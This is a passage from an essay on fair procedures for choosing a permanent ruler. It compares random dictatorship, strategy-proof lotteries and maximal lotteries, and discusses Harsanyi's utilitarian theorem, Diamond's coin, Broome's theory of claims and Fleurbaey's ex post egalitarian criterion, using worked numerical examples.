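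The pair vote, however, can give a one in three chance to an option that everyone ranks second out of four, even when everyone ranks the same option first. A group could lower such chances by mixing the pair vote with random dictatorship, but with four options and at least five voters, for every 10 percentage points of probability guaranteed to the Condorcet winner, some option that everyone likes less than another may get at least 6⅔ points. To keep such chances down to 5 percent, the group must use random dictatorship at least 80 percent of the time.

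Strategy-proof lotteries are also poor substitutes for ordinary voting rules. *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) compares the average score of the option a lottery picks with the highest score any option has. Suppose 1,100 people vote on a hundred options, and one option gets 110 first-place votes while the other 99 get ten each. Random dictatorship picks an option with 20 first-place votes on average, about 18 percent of the top option's total. The largest share of the top score that a strategy-proof lottery can guarantee falls in proportion to 1/√m as the number of options m grows.

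For the Borda count, the best guarantee is close to one half, which is hardly better than picking an option at random without looking at the ballots. Procaccia's proof places one popular option at a random position near the top of every ballot. A scheme that reads only one ballot can't identify this option, because it looks no different from the others near the top. A scheme limited to two options would probably leave it out. Since every strategy-proof scheme is a mixture of these two types, none can pick the popular option reliably. They have the same difficulty with d, whose merit is clear only from comparing several ballots.

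### Tolerating some lies

With strict rankings, weak strategy-proofness allows many more rules than Gibbard's standard. One rule that meets it picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives all options equal chances. This rule would choose d for Ana, Ben and Cara. If Ana ranked d last to stop it from winning, there would be no Condorcet winner, and she would face a draw among four options worth (100 + 60)/4 = 40 to her. She would gain from the lie only if d were worth less than 33⅓ to her, the same threshold below which she would prefer random dictatorship.

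The Condorcet rule is not ex post efficient, because it can pick an option that everyone likes less than some other option. Brandt and Lederer describe other weakly strategy-proof rules that are ex post efficient, and some that always choose the Condorcet winner and give such options as small a chance as the group likes. They suspect that no weakly strategy-proof rule can both always choose the Condorcet winner and be ex post efficient. If voters can rank options as tied, no weakly strategy-proof rule always chooses the Condorcet winner.

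Another approach is to require honesty only from people whose utilities lie in a certain range. Lederer studies a rule that picks an option for certain if all but k voters put it first, and otherwise uses the uniform draw. If a voter's best option is worth 100 and the worst 0, the voter has no reason to lie if their second choice is worth at most 100/(k + 1), which is 50 when k = 1. People who would be happy with their second choice may still have a reason to lie. Lederer also proves that if voters are almost indifferent between their top two options, no ex post efficient rule that keeps them honest can be much more decisive than the uniform draw.

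Choosing Condorcet winners without giving voters a reason to lie is harder still. With three options, the Condorcet rule gives voters no reason to lie if they value their second choice at exactly 50. Those who value it at less may want to turn a guaranteed second choice into a random draw, as Ana did when she swapped c and b, while those who value it at more may want to do the reverse. With four or more options, Lederer finds that, under mild symmetry conditions, choosing Condorcet winners gives somebody a reason to lie even if each ranking allows only one set of utilities.

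A practical objection is that voters seldom know enough about each other to lie well. In *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences*, McLennan (2007) models voters who think of everyone else's ranking as an independent random draw from the same population, and requires that a scheme give them no reason to lie, whatever they believe about that population. Uniform random dictatorship is still the only ex post efficient scheme that meets this requirement and treats voters alike, even when voters do not know how many others will turn out. This does not settle the objection, because McLennan's proof uses beliefs under which some combinations of ballots are vastly more likely than others, and a defender of another rule could reply that real voters do not hold such beliefs.

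### Options on a line, and shortlists

Gibbard's theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a group has to decide how much to spend, and each person likes an amount less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If Ana wants to spend nothing, Ben wants to spend 50 and Cara wants to spend 100, the group can choose the middle ideal, 50. Ana cannot lower the result by lying, because the middle stays at 50 if she claims to want any amount up to 50, and rises if she claims to want more. Random dictatorship would choose 0 or 100 two times out of three.

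This does not get d chosen. All three people rank d second, so d would have to be next to a, b and c on the line, but a point on a line has only two neighbours. With an odd number of voters, the middle ideal is always somebody's favourite, so the method never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first. It is also hard to see how everything different rulers might do could fit on one line.

Shortlists do not help d either. Even when voters consider every shortlisted option equally likely to win, the rules that Karmokar and colleagues identified in July 2026 shortlist only the favourites of one or two people. With up to three voters, or with four or more options, every qualifying rule draws one or two people with fixed probabilities. The extra rules for exactly three options also ignore second choices. Two people whose favourites are on the list might still agree on d afterwards, but the model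 does not include bargaining.

### Maximal lotteries

Some economists prefer to give up strategy-proofness altogether. Their best-known proposal is the maximal lottery, which Peter Fishburn and others put forward independently. It is based on a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer scores the difference in votes. A player who picks options at random using a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the other player does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists.

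If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise the chances depend on the margins. In the earlier example with five voters, option a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. The maximal lottery gives a 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, whereas random dictatorship gives a and b 40 percent each and c 20 percent. If the other player names c, for instance, a loses by one vote 60 percent of the time and b wins by three votes 20 percent of the time, so the losses and wins cancel out.

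*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that only maximal lotteries meet two conditions together. First, if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they must also choose it when they merge. Second, if someone adds near-copies of an option, the other options must keep their chances, and the copies must divide the original's chance as they would if they were the only options. Random dictatorship meets the first condition but only part of the second, since it preserves the other options' chances but may divide the original's chance differently.

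Maximal lotteries also use chance less often than random dictatorship, which draws lots whenever two people have different favourites. They need no draw when there is a Condorcet winner. In simulations with fifteen voters and a common model of political preferences, there was one 98 percent of the time with three options and 59 percent with fifty.

But maximal lotteries do not measure how much people like a compromise. The table compares three rules for Ana, Ben and Cara, with the options they consider almost worthless counted as zero.

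| Rule | Chance of d | Value to each if d is worth 60 | Value to each if d is worth 10 | Ever a reason to lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0% | 33 | 33 | No |
| Pair vote | 50% | 47 | 22 | No |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 60 | 10 | Yes |

Random dictatorship misses good compromises, but switching to the maximal lottery would mean imposing bad ones. Which mistake is worse depends on how good the compromises are likely to be.

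### What honesty is worth in one final choice

One argument for strategy-proofness is that, as Brandt and colleagues point out, all the good properties of a voting rule are in doubt once voters can gain by lying, because the proofs of those properties assume honest ballots. For example, a maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, who may not be the real Condorcet winner if some voters lied.

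Suppose d is worth 40 to Ana, Ben and Cara. If all three are honest, the maximal lottery gives each of them 40. If Ana alone moves b above d on her ballot, a, b and d each get a one-third chance, which is worth about 47 to her. If Ben and Cara also move their third choices above d, d loses every head-to-head vote and a, b and c each get a one-third chance. All three people then end up with 33, the same as under random dictatorship. If d is worth 60 instead, nobody gains by being the only liar. But if Ana expects the other two to lie, she cannot keep d in the lottery by being honest, because both of them will rank c above it.

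Lying can also lead to something worse than the draw. Suppose there is a fifth option, e, that all three like least, but each ranks it second to keep the others' favourites from winning. Then e beats every other option by at least two votes to one, so the maximal lottery is certain to pick it. This cannot happen under random dictatorship, because ranking e second has no effect.

A group that votes often can recover from such an accident. Brandl and colleagues suggest that voting by lottery suits small, frequent choices, such as where coworkers eat lunch, better than a presidential election. People who vote every day can learn that ranking e second is a bad idea, and they can stop trusting a colleague who lies. In a single, final vote, a lie is harder to plan because nobody has seen how the others behave under the rule, but a liar has more to gain and nobody can correct a mistake afterward.

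The guarantee of honesty therefore protects Ana, Ben and Cara if the vote would go badly, but gives up some of what they would gain if it went well. Suppose the maximal lottery gives each of them 60 if the vote goes well and nothing if it ends in e. The draw gives each of them 33 on average, so it is better only if the vote would go wrong more than 44 percent of the time. If d is worth 40 instead of 60, the draw is better once that risk exceeds 17 percent. The guarantee protects the group only from results that are bad for everyone, and the draw still leaves two of the three with nothing, permanently if the choice is final.

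## The case for equal chances

The two losers at least had a chance. If the group had named Ana ruler, Ben and Cara would also have ended up with nothing, and they would have known it from the start. Many people feel this difference matters, but the best-known theorem about adding up the interests of a group implies that it does not.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed how three modest-looking premises lead to a version of utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets them out for a fixed population:

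- How good a lottery is for each person depends on that person's expected utility.
- How good a lottery is overall also follows expected utility. Each outcome has a social value, and a lottery is worth the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

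It follows that the social value of a lottery is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W = w₁E[u₁] + w₂E[u₂] + … + wₙE[uₙ],

where E[uᵢ] is person i's expected utility and all the weights are positive.

The third premise implies that two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall, so social value can depend only on people's expected utilities. Suppose two lotteries differ only for Ana, the first is worth 0 to her and the second 100, and the second is 20 points better overall. A coin toss between them is worth 50 to Ana. The second premise implies that the toss is also halfway between them in social value, so it is 10 points better than the first lottery. Ana's first 50 points therefore add as much social value as her next 50. Social value rises in a straight line with each person's expected utility, and the slope is that person's weight.

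The theorem does not fix the weights. With equal weights and the values from the earlier table, naming Ana as ruler is worth 100 + 0 + 0 = 100. The uniform draw is worth 33⅓ to each of the three, which also adds up to 100. The compromise d is worth 180. A follower of Harsanyi would therefore choose d. If d were not available, they would be indifferent between a draw and an appointment.

Harsanyi had a second argument for the same sum. He imagined an observer who does not know which member of society they will be and has an equal chance of being each one. If Ana is going to rule, the observer has a one in three chance of being Ana, which is worth 33⅓. If the group draws a ruler by lot instead, the observer's prospects are still worth 33⅓. An appointment is already a lottery for the observer, so a real lottery adds nothing. But Ben knows that he is Ben, so an imaginary chance of being Ana is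 no use to him.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, and that Harsanyi never showed they measure well-being. Greaves defends him by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Whatever the utilities measure, this dispute makes little difference to Ben, because the sum takes no account of how chances are spread.

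A different limitation matters more when the group is choosing a ruler. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that it does not extend well to settings where people form their own. Everyone can agree on the odds of a draw, but the theorem does not straightforwardly apply if Ana and Ben disagree about how likely Cara is to turn cruel once she has won.

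### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection in 1967. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use a version with one donated kidney and two patients, here called Ana and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. In *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, Segal counts getting the kidney as 1 and going without as 0.

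| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ana | Ana gets it | Ana gets it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ana gets it | Ben gets it | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The sums are equal, so by Harsanyi's theorem the two policies are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake."

This preference conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better. A stands for "Ana gets the kidney" and B for "Ben gets the kidney".

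1. The two patients are alike in every way that matters, so A and B are equally good.
2. Mix each of them half and half with A. By the independence axiom, ½A + ½A and ½B + ½A must be equally good too.
3. The first mixture is just A for certain, and the second is the coin toss.
4. The coin toss is therefore exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ana outright.

Anyone who prefers the coin has to reject one of these steps, and Diamond rejected the second. The conflict remains even without an exact tie. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to Ana and only 0.99 to Ben. The toss is then worth 0.995 in total, so the axiom requires society to give the kidney to Ana, though most people who liked the coin before will probably still like it. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows more generally that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the axiom.

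Harsanyi's side has a strong reply, which is that tossing the coin never leads to a better result than appointing Ana. If the coin lands heads, Ana gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands tails, the toss gives the kidney to Ben instead, which is equally good. This reasoning relies on the sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two policies should depend only on the cases where their results differ. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called the principle "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben's chance depends on heads and tails together, so judging each case separately leaves it out.

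### Giving chances a value

If Diamond is right, at least one of Harsanyi's premises must be rejected, unless the outcomes should be described more fully. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber note in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (2022) that attempts to account for equal chances have dropped the premise of expected utility for society, while attempts to judge by results have dropped the unanimity premise.

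The first kind of repair is to assess how equally people's prospects are spread. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) describe this approach in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, though they reject it in the end. It treats a policy as a lottery for each person, works out what each lottery is worth, and compares these values across people. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with poor prospects. Naming Ana as ruler scores √100 + √0 + √0 = 10. The uniform draw scores 3 × √33⅓, or about 17, and the compromise d scores about 23. The draw now beats the appointment, but d still beats the draw.

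Bradley and Stefánsson look for an explanation in how people value risks. If half a chance of a kidney were worth 0.6 to each patient instead of 0.5, the values of the coin toss would add up to 1.2, more than the 1 from giving the kidney to one patient outright. But the best-known rivals to expected utility theory are designed largely for people who dislike risk, who value half a chance at less than 0.5.

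Tossing the coin can still be the better choice if society dislikes inequality more than the patients dislike risk. Suppose the kidney would give either patient ten more years of life, and each considers a 50% chance of ten years only as good as four years for certain. The toss is therefore worth four years to each patient. Society should toss the coin if it considers ten years for one patient and none for the other only as good as three years each, but not if it considers that distribution as good as four and a half years each. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this too fragile a basis for the widespread judgement that the coin is fairer. They prefer a theory in which people and societies can value chances for their own sake, as well as for the goods they might bring.

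### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome gives a different explanation of why chances matter. Broome (1984) argues in *Selecting people randomly* that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice. His own theory is based on claims, which are reasons for giving someone a good that are also duties owed to that person. For example, parents owe their children attention, so the children have a claim to it. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, but not every need creates one. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim on most of the people who own onions.

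On this theory, fairness requires that claims "be satisfied in proportion to their strength." As Piller emphasises in *Treating Broome Fairly*, it concerns only how people fare relative to each other. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to the kidney, the perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. Tossing a coin is second best, because it treats them equally in the procedure but unequally in the result. Giving the kidney to Ana outright treats them unequally in both.

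Fairness is only one consideration, though. Throwing the kidney away would let someone die, which is a good reason to accept the lesser fairness of a coin toss. When less is at stake, equal treatment may matter more. Piller imagines two children who want different outings on a Sunday afternoon and would each rather stay at home than see the other win a coin toss. He thinks their preference has some merit.

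Broome described an equal chance as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, and readers disagree about what he meant. One interpretation is that a chance is a share of the good. Two people who can split a cake get half each, so two people who can't split a kidney each get a one-half chance of receiving it. Piller rejects this interpretation because nothing is left over once a cake has been divided, whereas after a lottery one person has the whole kidney. He thinks Broome meant only that giving people equal chances is one relevant way of treating them equally.

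These two interpretations differ on what the losers of a draw for ruler can complain about. If a chance is a share of power, Ben and Cara have already had their shares and have no complaint about fairness. If a chance is only one kind of equal treatment, they can still complain that Ana has all the power and they have none, although they would have had a further complaint if somebody had appointed her without a draw. The second view is more convincing when the power is permanent, because a chance that Ben held for one afternoon cannot do much for him in the decades that follow.

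When claims are unequal, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. He writes that weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones." The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one dose of medicine could save either your life or his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would leave roughly a one in a thousand chance that he keeps his finger and you die. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving you the medicine without a lottery.

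Piller agrees about this case but thinks that Broome's theory can handle it. A weighted lottery is fair as a procedure, but if the weaker claim wins, the result is very unfair. When claims differ greatly, it is therefore fairer to satisfy the stronger one directly. When they are nearly equal, the lottery is more attractive. If two hungry people each have a 50 percent chance of getting some food, and one becomes very slightly less hungry, it would be strange for his fair chance to drop to zero. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raise the more practical objection that it is almost impossible to work out what the weights should be.

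### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome also has a way to prefer the coin and keep the independence axiom. As Bradley and Stefánsson describe it, he includes any unfairness in the description of the outcome. "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ana gets the kidney because the hospital picked her", just as earning money is different from stealing it.

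Suppose being passed over without a chance harms Ben by 0.2. Giving the kidney to Ana outright is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the coin toss is still worth 1. The earlier derivation fails because it assumed that A was the same outcome whether it came from a toss or an appointment. The preference for the coin then satisfies the axiom and is even consistent with maximising the sum of utilities.

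But the same argument can reconcile any preference with the axiom. Suppose a hospital prefers tossing a coin to choosing outright when the coin is silver, but prefers choosing outright when it is copper. It can claim that receiving a kidney through the toss of a silver coin is a different outcome from receiving one through the toss of a copper coin. If every such difference counts, nobody can violate the axiom.

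A sensible response is to count only differences that give someone a good reason to care. This rules out the metal of the coin but seems to include unfair treatment. The axiom then cannot settle the argument with Diamond, because applying it requires first deciding whether the unfairness is a real loss, which was the original question.

Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in Broome's approach but point out that it leaves open how exactly to redescribe the outcomes, and whether this can be done without contradiction. For instance, expected utility theory normally compares all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that is certain to produce "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss". No such lottery can exist, because a toss that Ana was certain to win would not be fair.

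### From kidneys to rulers

If someone has to rule, and the candidates all have an equal claim and would rule equally well, a fair draw is better than appointing one of them. The losers are no worse off than they would have been under an appointment, and they have had the same chance as the winner. On Broome's theory, the draw is therefore fairer and no worse in any other way.

The gain is limited, however, because d treats Ana, Ben and Cara equally in both procedure and result. Even if d is worth only 10 to each of them, it is the fairer option, though the group may reasonably decide that perfect equality is not worth losing 23 points each.

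Broome's theory also suggests having no ruler at all. When people have equal claims to a good they cannot share, the perfectly fair response is to give it to nobody. This would be a terrible waste of a kidney, but it may not be a waste of permanent power, since the world could go on much as before if nobody held it. Piller mentions two rival states that might both prefer a prestigious project to go to neither of them. The kidney analogy therefore supports a draw only if a lasting ruler is unavoidable or would bring benefits that people could not get otherwise.

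### A majority that loses

So far each person has had a different favourite. When people form factions, each faction's chance of winning is proportional to its size. If 60 people out of a hundred want one future and 40 want another, the larger group has a 40 percent chance of losing.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argues that the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, which gives all six an equal chance of survival. Drawing one of the six at random and saving that person's group would give each of the five a 5/6 chance and the sixth person only a 1/6 chance. By this standard, random dictatorship is unfair to minorities, though many people would think it unfair to majorities.

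These opposite complaints depend on Saunders's distinction between deciding and getting one's way. If each person has a claim to get their way, equal treatment requires a coin toss between the two futures, however many people want each. But if each has a claim to be the one who decides, it requires a draw among the people. The table compares the options for the group of a hundred.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the 60 | Chance for each of the 40 | People who get their way, on average |
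|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 60 |
| Draw one person | 60% | 40% | 52 |
| Toss a coin between the two futures | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Broome thinks a rescuer should save five people rather than toss a coin between them and one other, because the greater good of saving the five overrides fairness. If everyone has equally much at stake, the same reasoning favours majority rule, and its strength depends on how many more people would get their way than under the draw. When the split is 60–40, a majority vote gives 8 more people per hundred their way, on average, than the draw does. With two options, this difference is greatest at 75–25, where it is 12.5 people per hundred, and it is less than one at 51–49 and at 99–1.

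Such averages are a poor guide to a single permanent draw, in which the luck never evens out. But a permanent choice by majority rule shuts out the minority completely, and 40 people in every hundred is a large minority. Whether this justifies the draw depends on how bad losing would be for each side. If the majority would leave the minority in peace but the minority would not do the same, giving the minority a 40 percent chance of ruling makes the procedure fairer but puts the majority at serious risk.

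### Whether anyone has a claim to power

Nobody would choose a surgeon by drawing lots among everyone in the hospital. Perhaps people with better judgement should likewise have a better chance of ruling, or be appointed outright. A lottery with fixed but unequal chances would still give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

On Broome's theory, though, good judgement probably does not give a candidate a stronger claim, because a claim is a duty owed to the candidate. A hospital should let a skilled surgeon operate for the patients' sake, not because it owes her the chance. Likewise, if Ana is wiser than Ben, the reason to let her rule is that other people would be better off. That reason is separate from fairness and has to be weighed against it, like the reason to save five people instead of one. If it is strong enough, it supports appointing Ana, not just improving her odds.

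Suppose Ana's rule would be worth 60 to each of the others, because she would take their interests into account, while Ben and Cara would still leave everyone else with nothing. If the group names Ana, she gets 100 and the others get 60 each. If it draws a ruler, Ben and Cara each have a one in three chance of 100 and a one in three chance of 60, so their prospects are worth about 53 each. Ana's are worth only about 33. All three would therefore prefer to name Ana, as they would whenever her rule is worth more than 50 to each of the others. The draw gives everyone an equal chance to rule, but the most generous person has the worst prospects because nobody else would be as generous to her.

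The group may not agree that Ana is wise or generous, and her own opinion is weak evidence. People would probably disagree less about who should rule if they could measure good judgement reliably. With equal chances, nobody has to make this assessment, which may be a reason to prefer them when every proposed ranking comes from someone who would benefit from it.

Perhaps nobody has a claim to rule other people. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that the philosopher John Rawls counted power among the basic goods that society distributes, and wanted everyone to have an equal opportunity to hold political office and influence political decisions. But he also gave priority to equal liberties for all, and a lasting ruler could abolish everyone else's liberties, along with their opportunity to hold office later. Rawls's support for a fair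 chance of limited office within a free society therefore does not obviously extend to a chance of unlimited power over it.

If no one has a claim to rule, what matters is people's claims against whoever does rule, such as claims to safety, liberty and a decent share of resources. An appointed ruler who respected these claims equally would treat people more fairly than a tyrant who won a fair draw. Some of these claims may be to goods that people can divide, in which case equal claims support equal shares. The argument for drawing lots would then apply only to decisions that people cannot divide.

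## The case for judging by results

Whoever wins the draw between Ana, Ben and Cara will end up with 100, and the other two with nothing. All three can know this before the draw. Ex post egalitarians think a group should therefore judge the draw by the distributions it can lead to. They rate each possible distribution, counting inequality against it, and then average the ratings, weighted by probability. Ex ante egalitarians first average each person's possible outcomes and then ask how equal these expectations are, which is why they consider a draw fairer than an appointment.

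The order makes no difference to a utilitarian, who ignores inequality, but for an egalitarian it determines whether choosing a ruler by lot is any better than naming one.

### Turning an unequal distribution into one number

To average over results, an egalitarian needs a number for each distribution. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses the equally distributed equivalent, an idea from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson. It is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. A classic formula for it is

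e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ)) / n],

where u₁ to uₙ are people's levels of well-being. The function φ rises less steeply at higher levels, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Applying φ⁻¹ at the end reverses φ and returns the answer to the original scale.

Suppose φ is the square root and Ana rules. The square roots of 100, 0 and 0 are 10, 0 and 0. Their average is 3⅓, and the square of 3⅓ is about 11.1. Ana's rule is then as good as everyone having a well-being of about 11.1, although average well-being under her rule is 33⅓.

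Fleurbaey judges a lottery by the expected value of this number, which he calls the expected equally distributed equivalent. The draw for a ruler leads to 11.1 whoever wins, so its expected value is 11.1. Naming Ana outright also gives 11.1, so by this criterion the draw itself adds no fairness. The compromise d gives 60.

Under Fleurbaey's criterion, a compromise also doesn't have to be worth as much to beat the draw. Before the draw, each of the three would accept d only if it were worth more than 33⅓ to them. By the criterion with square roots, d is better than the draw whenever it is worth more than 11.1 to each of them. With ten people who each have their own favourite and consider the others' favourites worthless, the thresholds are 10 and 1.

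These figures require stronger assumptions than the earlier ones. Ana's 0 and Ben's 0 must mean the same level of well-being, and the level itself matters. If the losers of the draw still led decent lives, so that the three ended up with 200, 100 and 100, the equivalent would be about 129.5 and the average 133.3. The loss from inequality would then be less than 4 points, compared with 22 when the losers have nothing.

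### Why Fleurbaey averages the equivalents

A simpler ex post method, which Adler and Sanchirico favour, adds up the transformed values for each result and averages the sums. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana, Ben and Cara 100 each on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative gives them 40 each for certain. With square roots, the sums for the toss are 30 and 0, which average 15, while the certain option scores about 19. The method rejects the toss, though all three prefer it and would end up equal either way. Their utilities already include any dislike of risk, so the square roots make society more cautious than any of its members. Fleurbaey's criterion avoids this because the equivalent is 100 on heads and 0 on tails, so the toss is worth 50, as it is to each person.

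The ex ante method has a different fault, which Fleurbaey illustrates with climate change. In his example, two regions each have 50, and a change in the climate will leave one with 100 and the other with nothing, with equal chances. Each region's expected amount is still 50, so an ex ante egalitarian must consider the change harmless. Yet the same egalitarian is certain to regard the result as a disaster afterwards, whichever region suffers.

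Fleurbaey rules out such faults with three conditions:

- If one option leads to a better distribution than another in every possible case, it is better overall, and if it leads to one at least as good in every case, it is at least as good overall.
- If luck will leave everyone equally well off, whatever happens, society follows people's expected utilities.
- If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

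He defends the first condition by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows exactly what will happen. If one option leads to the better distribution in every case, the planner can already guess that the adviser would recommend it, so choosing the other would be foolish.

His criterion follows from the conditions in two steps. Each possible result of the draw for a ruler is as good as 11.1 for everyone, so the first condition lets the planner replace each result with that equivalent. No inequality remains, so the second condition applies, and the lottery is worth the average of the equivalents. The argument works for any lottery. It does not determine how much inequality should count, and a utilitarian can accept all three conditions by using average well-being as the equivalent.

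Some people reject the second condition because bad luck is a catastrophe for the whole group when everyone gambles together. Fleurbaey suspects they are really worried about later generations, whose existence such a catastrophe might threaten. In his framework the population already includes those generations, so the planner has counted that loss.

### When everyone prefers the gamble

The criterion has its own drawback, which appears when Ana and Ben can either have 40 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing.

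| Option | Ana expects | Ben expects | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 each for certain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Coin toss for 100 and 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the coin, and nobody else is involved, but a planner who uses Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots will give them 40 each. This violates Harsanyi's premise that society should respect unanimity. A planner who minded inequality less, and considered 100 and 0 as good as 45 each, would toss the coin, but would still overrule Ana and Ben if the safe option were worth 47 each. Any planner who dislikes inequality will overrule them at some safe amount just below 50.

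Fleurbaey replies that their agreement deserves little respect because it depends on ignorance. The planner already knows that one person will end up with 100 and the other with nothing. An impartial planner does not care which person gets the 100. If Ana and Ben knew how the coin would land, they would no longer agree, because the winner would want the toss and the loser would want the 40. Economists normally give people's informed preferences priority over their uninformed ones.

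They already discount some unanimous agreements too. If Ana accepts a bet because she thinks the coin favours heads, and Ben accepts it because he thinks it favours tails, at least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement carries little weight. Fleurbaey goes further and discounts the agreement even when both have the odds right.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) applies the argument to policies that are slightly worse for each person in expectation but much better for those who end up worst off. One example is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009. A health authority that screens a large population can be almost certain that some people will do badly under either policy, though it cannot identify them in advance.

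However, full information alone does not favour the safe option, because it turns Ana and Ben's agreement into a disagreement, and somebody still has to decide whose preference counts for more. A fully informed utilitarian would choose the toss, because 100 and 0 add up to more than 40 and 40. Fleurbaey sides with the loser because the loser is worse off. The argument therefore removes an objection to putting the worst-off person first, but it gives people who were not already inclined to do so no reason to start.

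*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related doubt about unanimity, arguing that the principle of following everyone's expectations is not fully defined because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. Ben expects 50 from the coin toss, but "whoever loses the toss" expects nothing. On the reading the author considers more promising, a policy is better for everyone only if it is better however we pick people out. The coin toss fails that test, so a planner who chose 40 for each person would not violate unanimity.

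### Whether accepting the risk settles the matter

Ana and Ben might answer that they know one of them will lose. They accept the risk because the chance of winning is worth it, and people often take such risks.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, explain why this reply has some force. They imagine a child, Albert, with poor eyesight. If a stranger does nothing, Albert has an even chance of gaining full sight or losing a little more of it. If the gain is large enough compared with the loss, the stranger can justify doing nothing to Albert, even if his sight gets worse, because the gamble was the best prospect for him. In a second case, the possible gain goes to another child, Bob, and Albert faces only the possible loss. If Albert's sight then gets worse, the stranger can tell him only that he ran the risk for Bob's sake, which is a much weaker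 justification.

The coin toss is closer to the first case, because Ana and Ben each get a chance of winning along with the risk of losing. A planner can tell the loser that the toss offered them more than the safe option did. If the planner had simply named Ana, the planner could not tell Ben this. A draw therefore differs from an appointment in a way that Fleurbaey's criterion does not capture when applied to final well-being alone.

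But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey limit this justification to cases where a person's fate can be considered alone, or where everyone ends up equally well off. The loser of the toss can admit that the risk was reasonable for him and still ask why the group chose a gamble certain to leave someone with nothing when it could have given them both 40.

Actual consent is a further reason to allow the toss. Albert is a child in the example so that respect for his choices does not complicate it, but two adults who want to bet with each other have some right to do so. That right depends on actual agreement, so a planner who only predicts that everyone would agree cannot rely on it. The right is also weaker when the stakes are permanent, since most people doubt that anyone can validly stake their whole future on a coin toss.

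### When only one person gambles

The full-information argument works because one person's gain is the other's loss. It doesn't apply when Ana gambles alone and Ben's well-being stays the same, but Fleurbaey's criterion can still forbid the gamble. Three options, all decided by the same coin toss, illustrate this.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | Ana 40, Ben 40 | Ana 40, Ben 40 |
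| Ana gambles alone | Ana 81, Ben 40 | Ana 1, Ben 40 |
| Both share a gamble | Ana 59, Ben 59 | Ana 19, Ben 19 |

It seems that society should let Ana gamble alone, since she expects 41 instead of the safe 40 and Ben loses nothing. Playing safe is better than the shared gamble, from which both expect only 39, so Ana's lone gamble should be better than the shared one. But with square roots, the shared gamble is better whichever way the coin lands. Its equivalents are 59 on heads and 19 on tails, compared with 58.7 and 13.4 for the lone gamble.

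Fleurbaey proves that anyone who keeps his first condition, and always accepts a gamble that affects only those who want it and affects them all equally, must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of expected utilities. This is Harsanyi's conclusion, reached from weaker premises. An egalitarian therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. Fleurbaey considers this a more serious challenge to his approach than the ordinary appeal to unanimity, because Ana's gamble is not sure to hurt anyone.

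The problem is even stranger if Ben is dead. Past generations are the only people who face no risk, and their well-being can affect what the criterion recommends for the living. If Ben's life was worth 40, Ana's lone gamble is worth about 36, less than the 40 from playing safe. If his life was worth nothing, the gamble is worth 10.25 and playing safe is worth 10, so she may gamble. A planner could leave out the dead, but then the best choice might change as people died, even if nothing else did.

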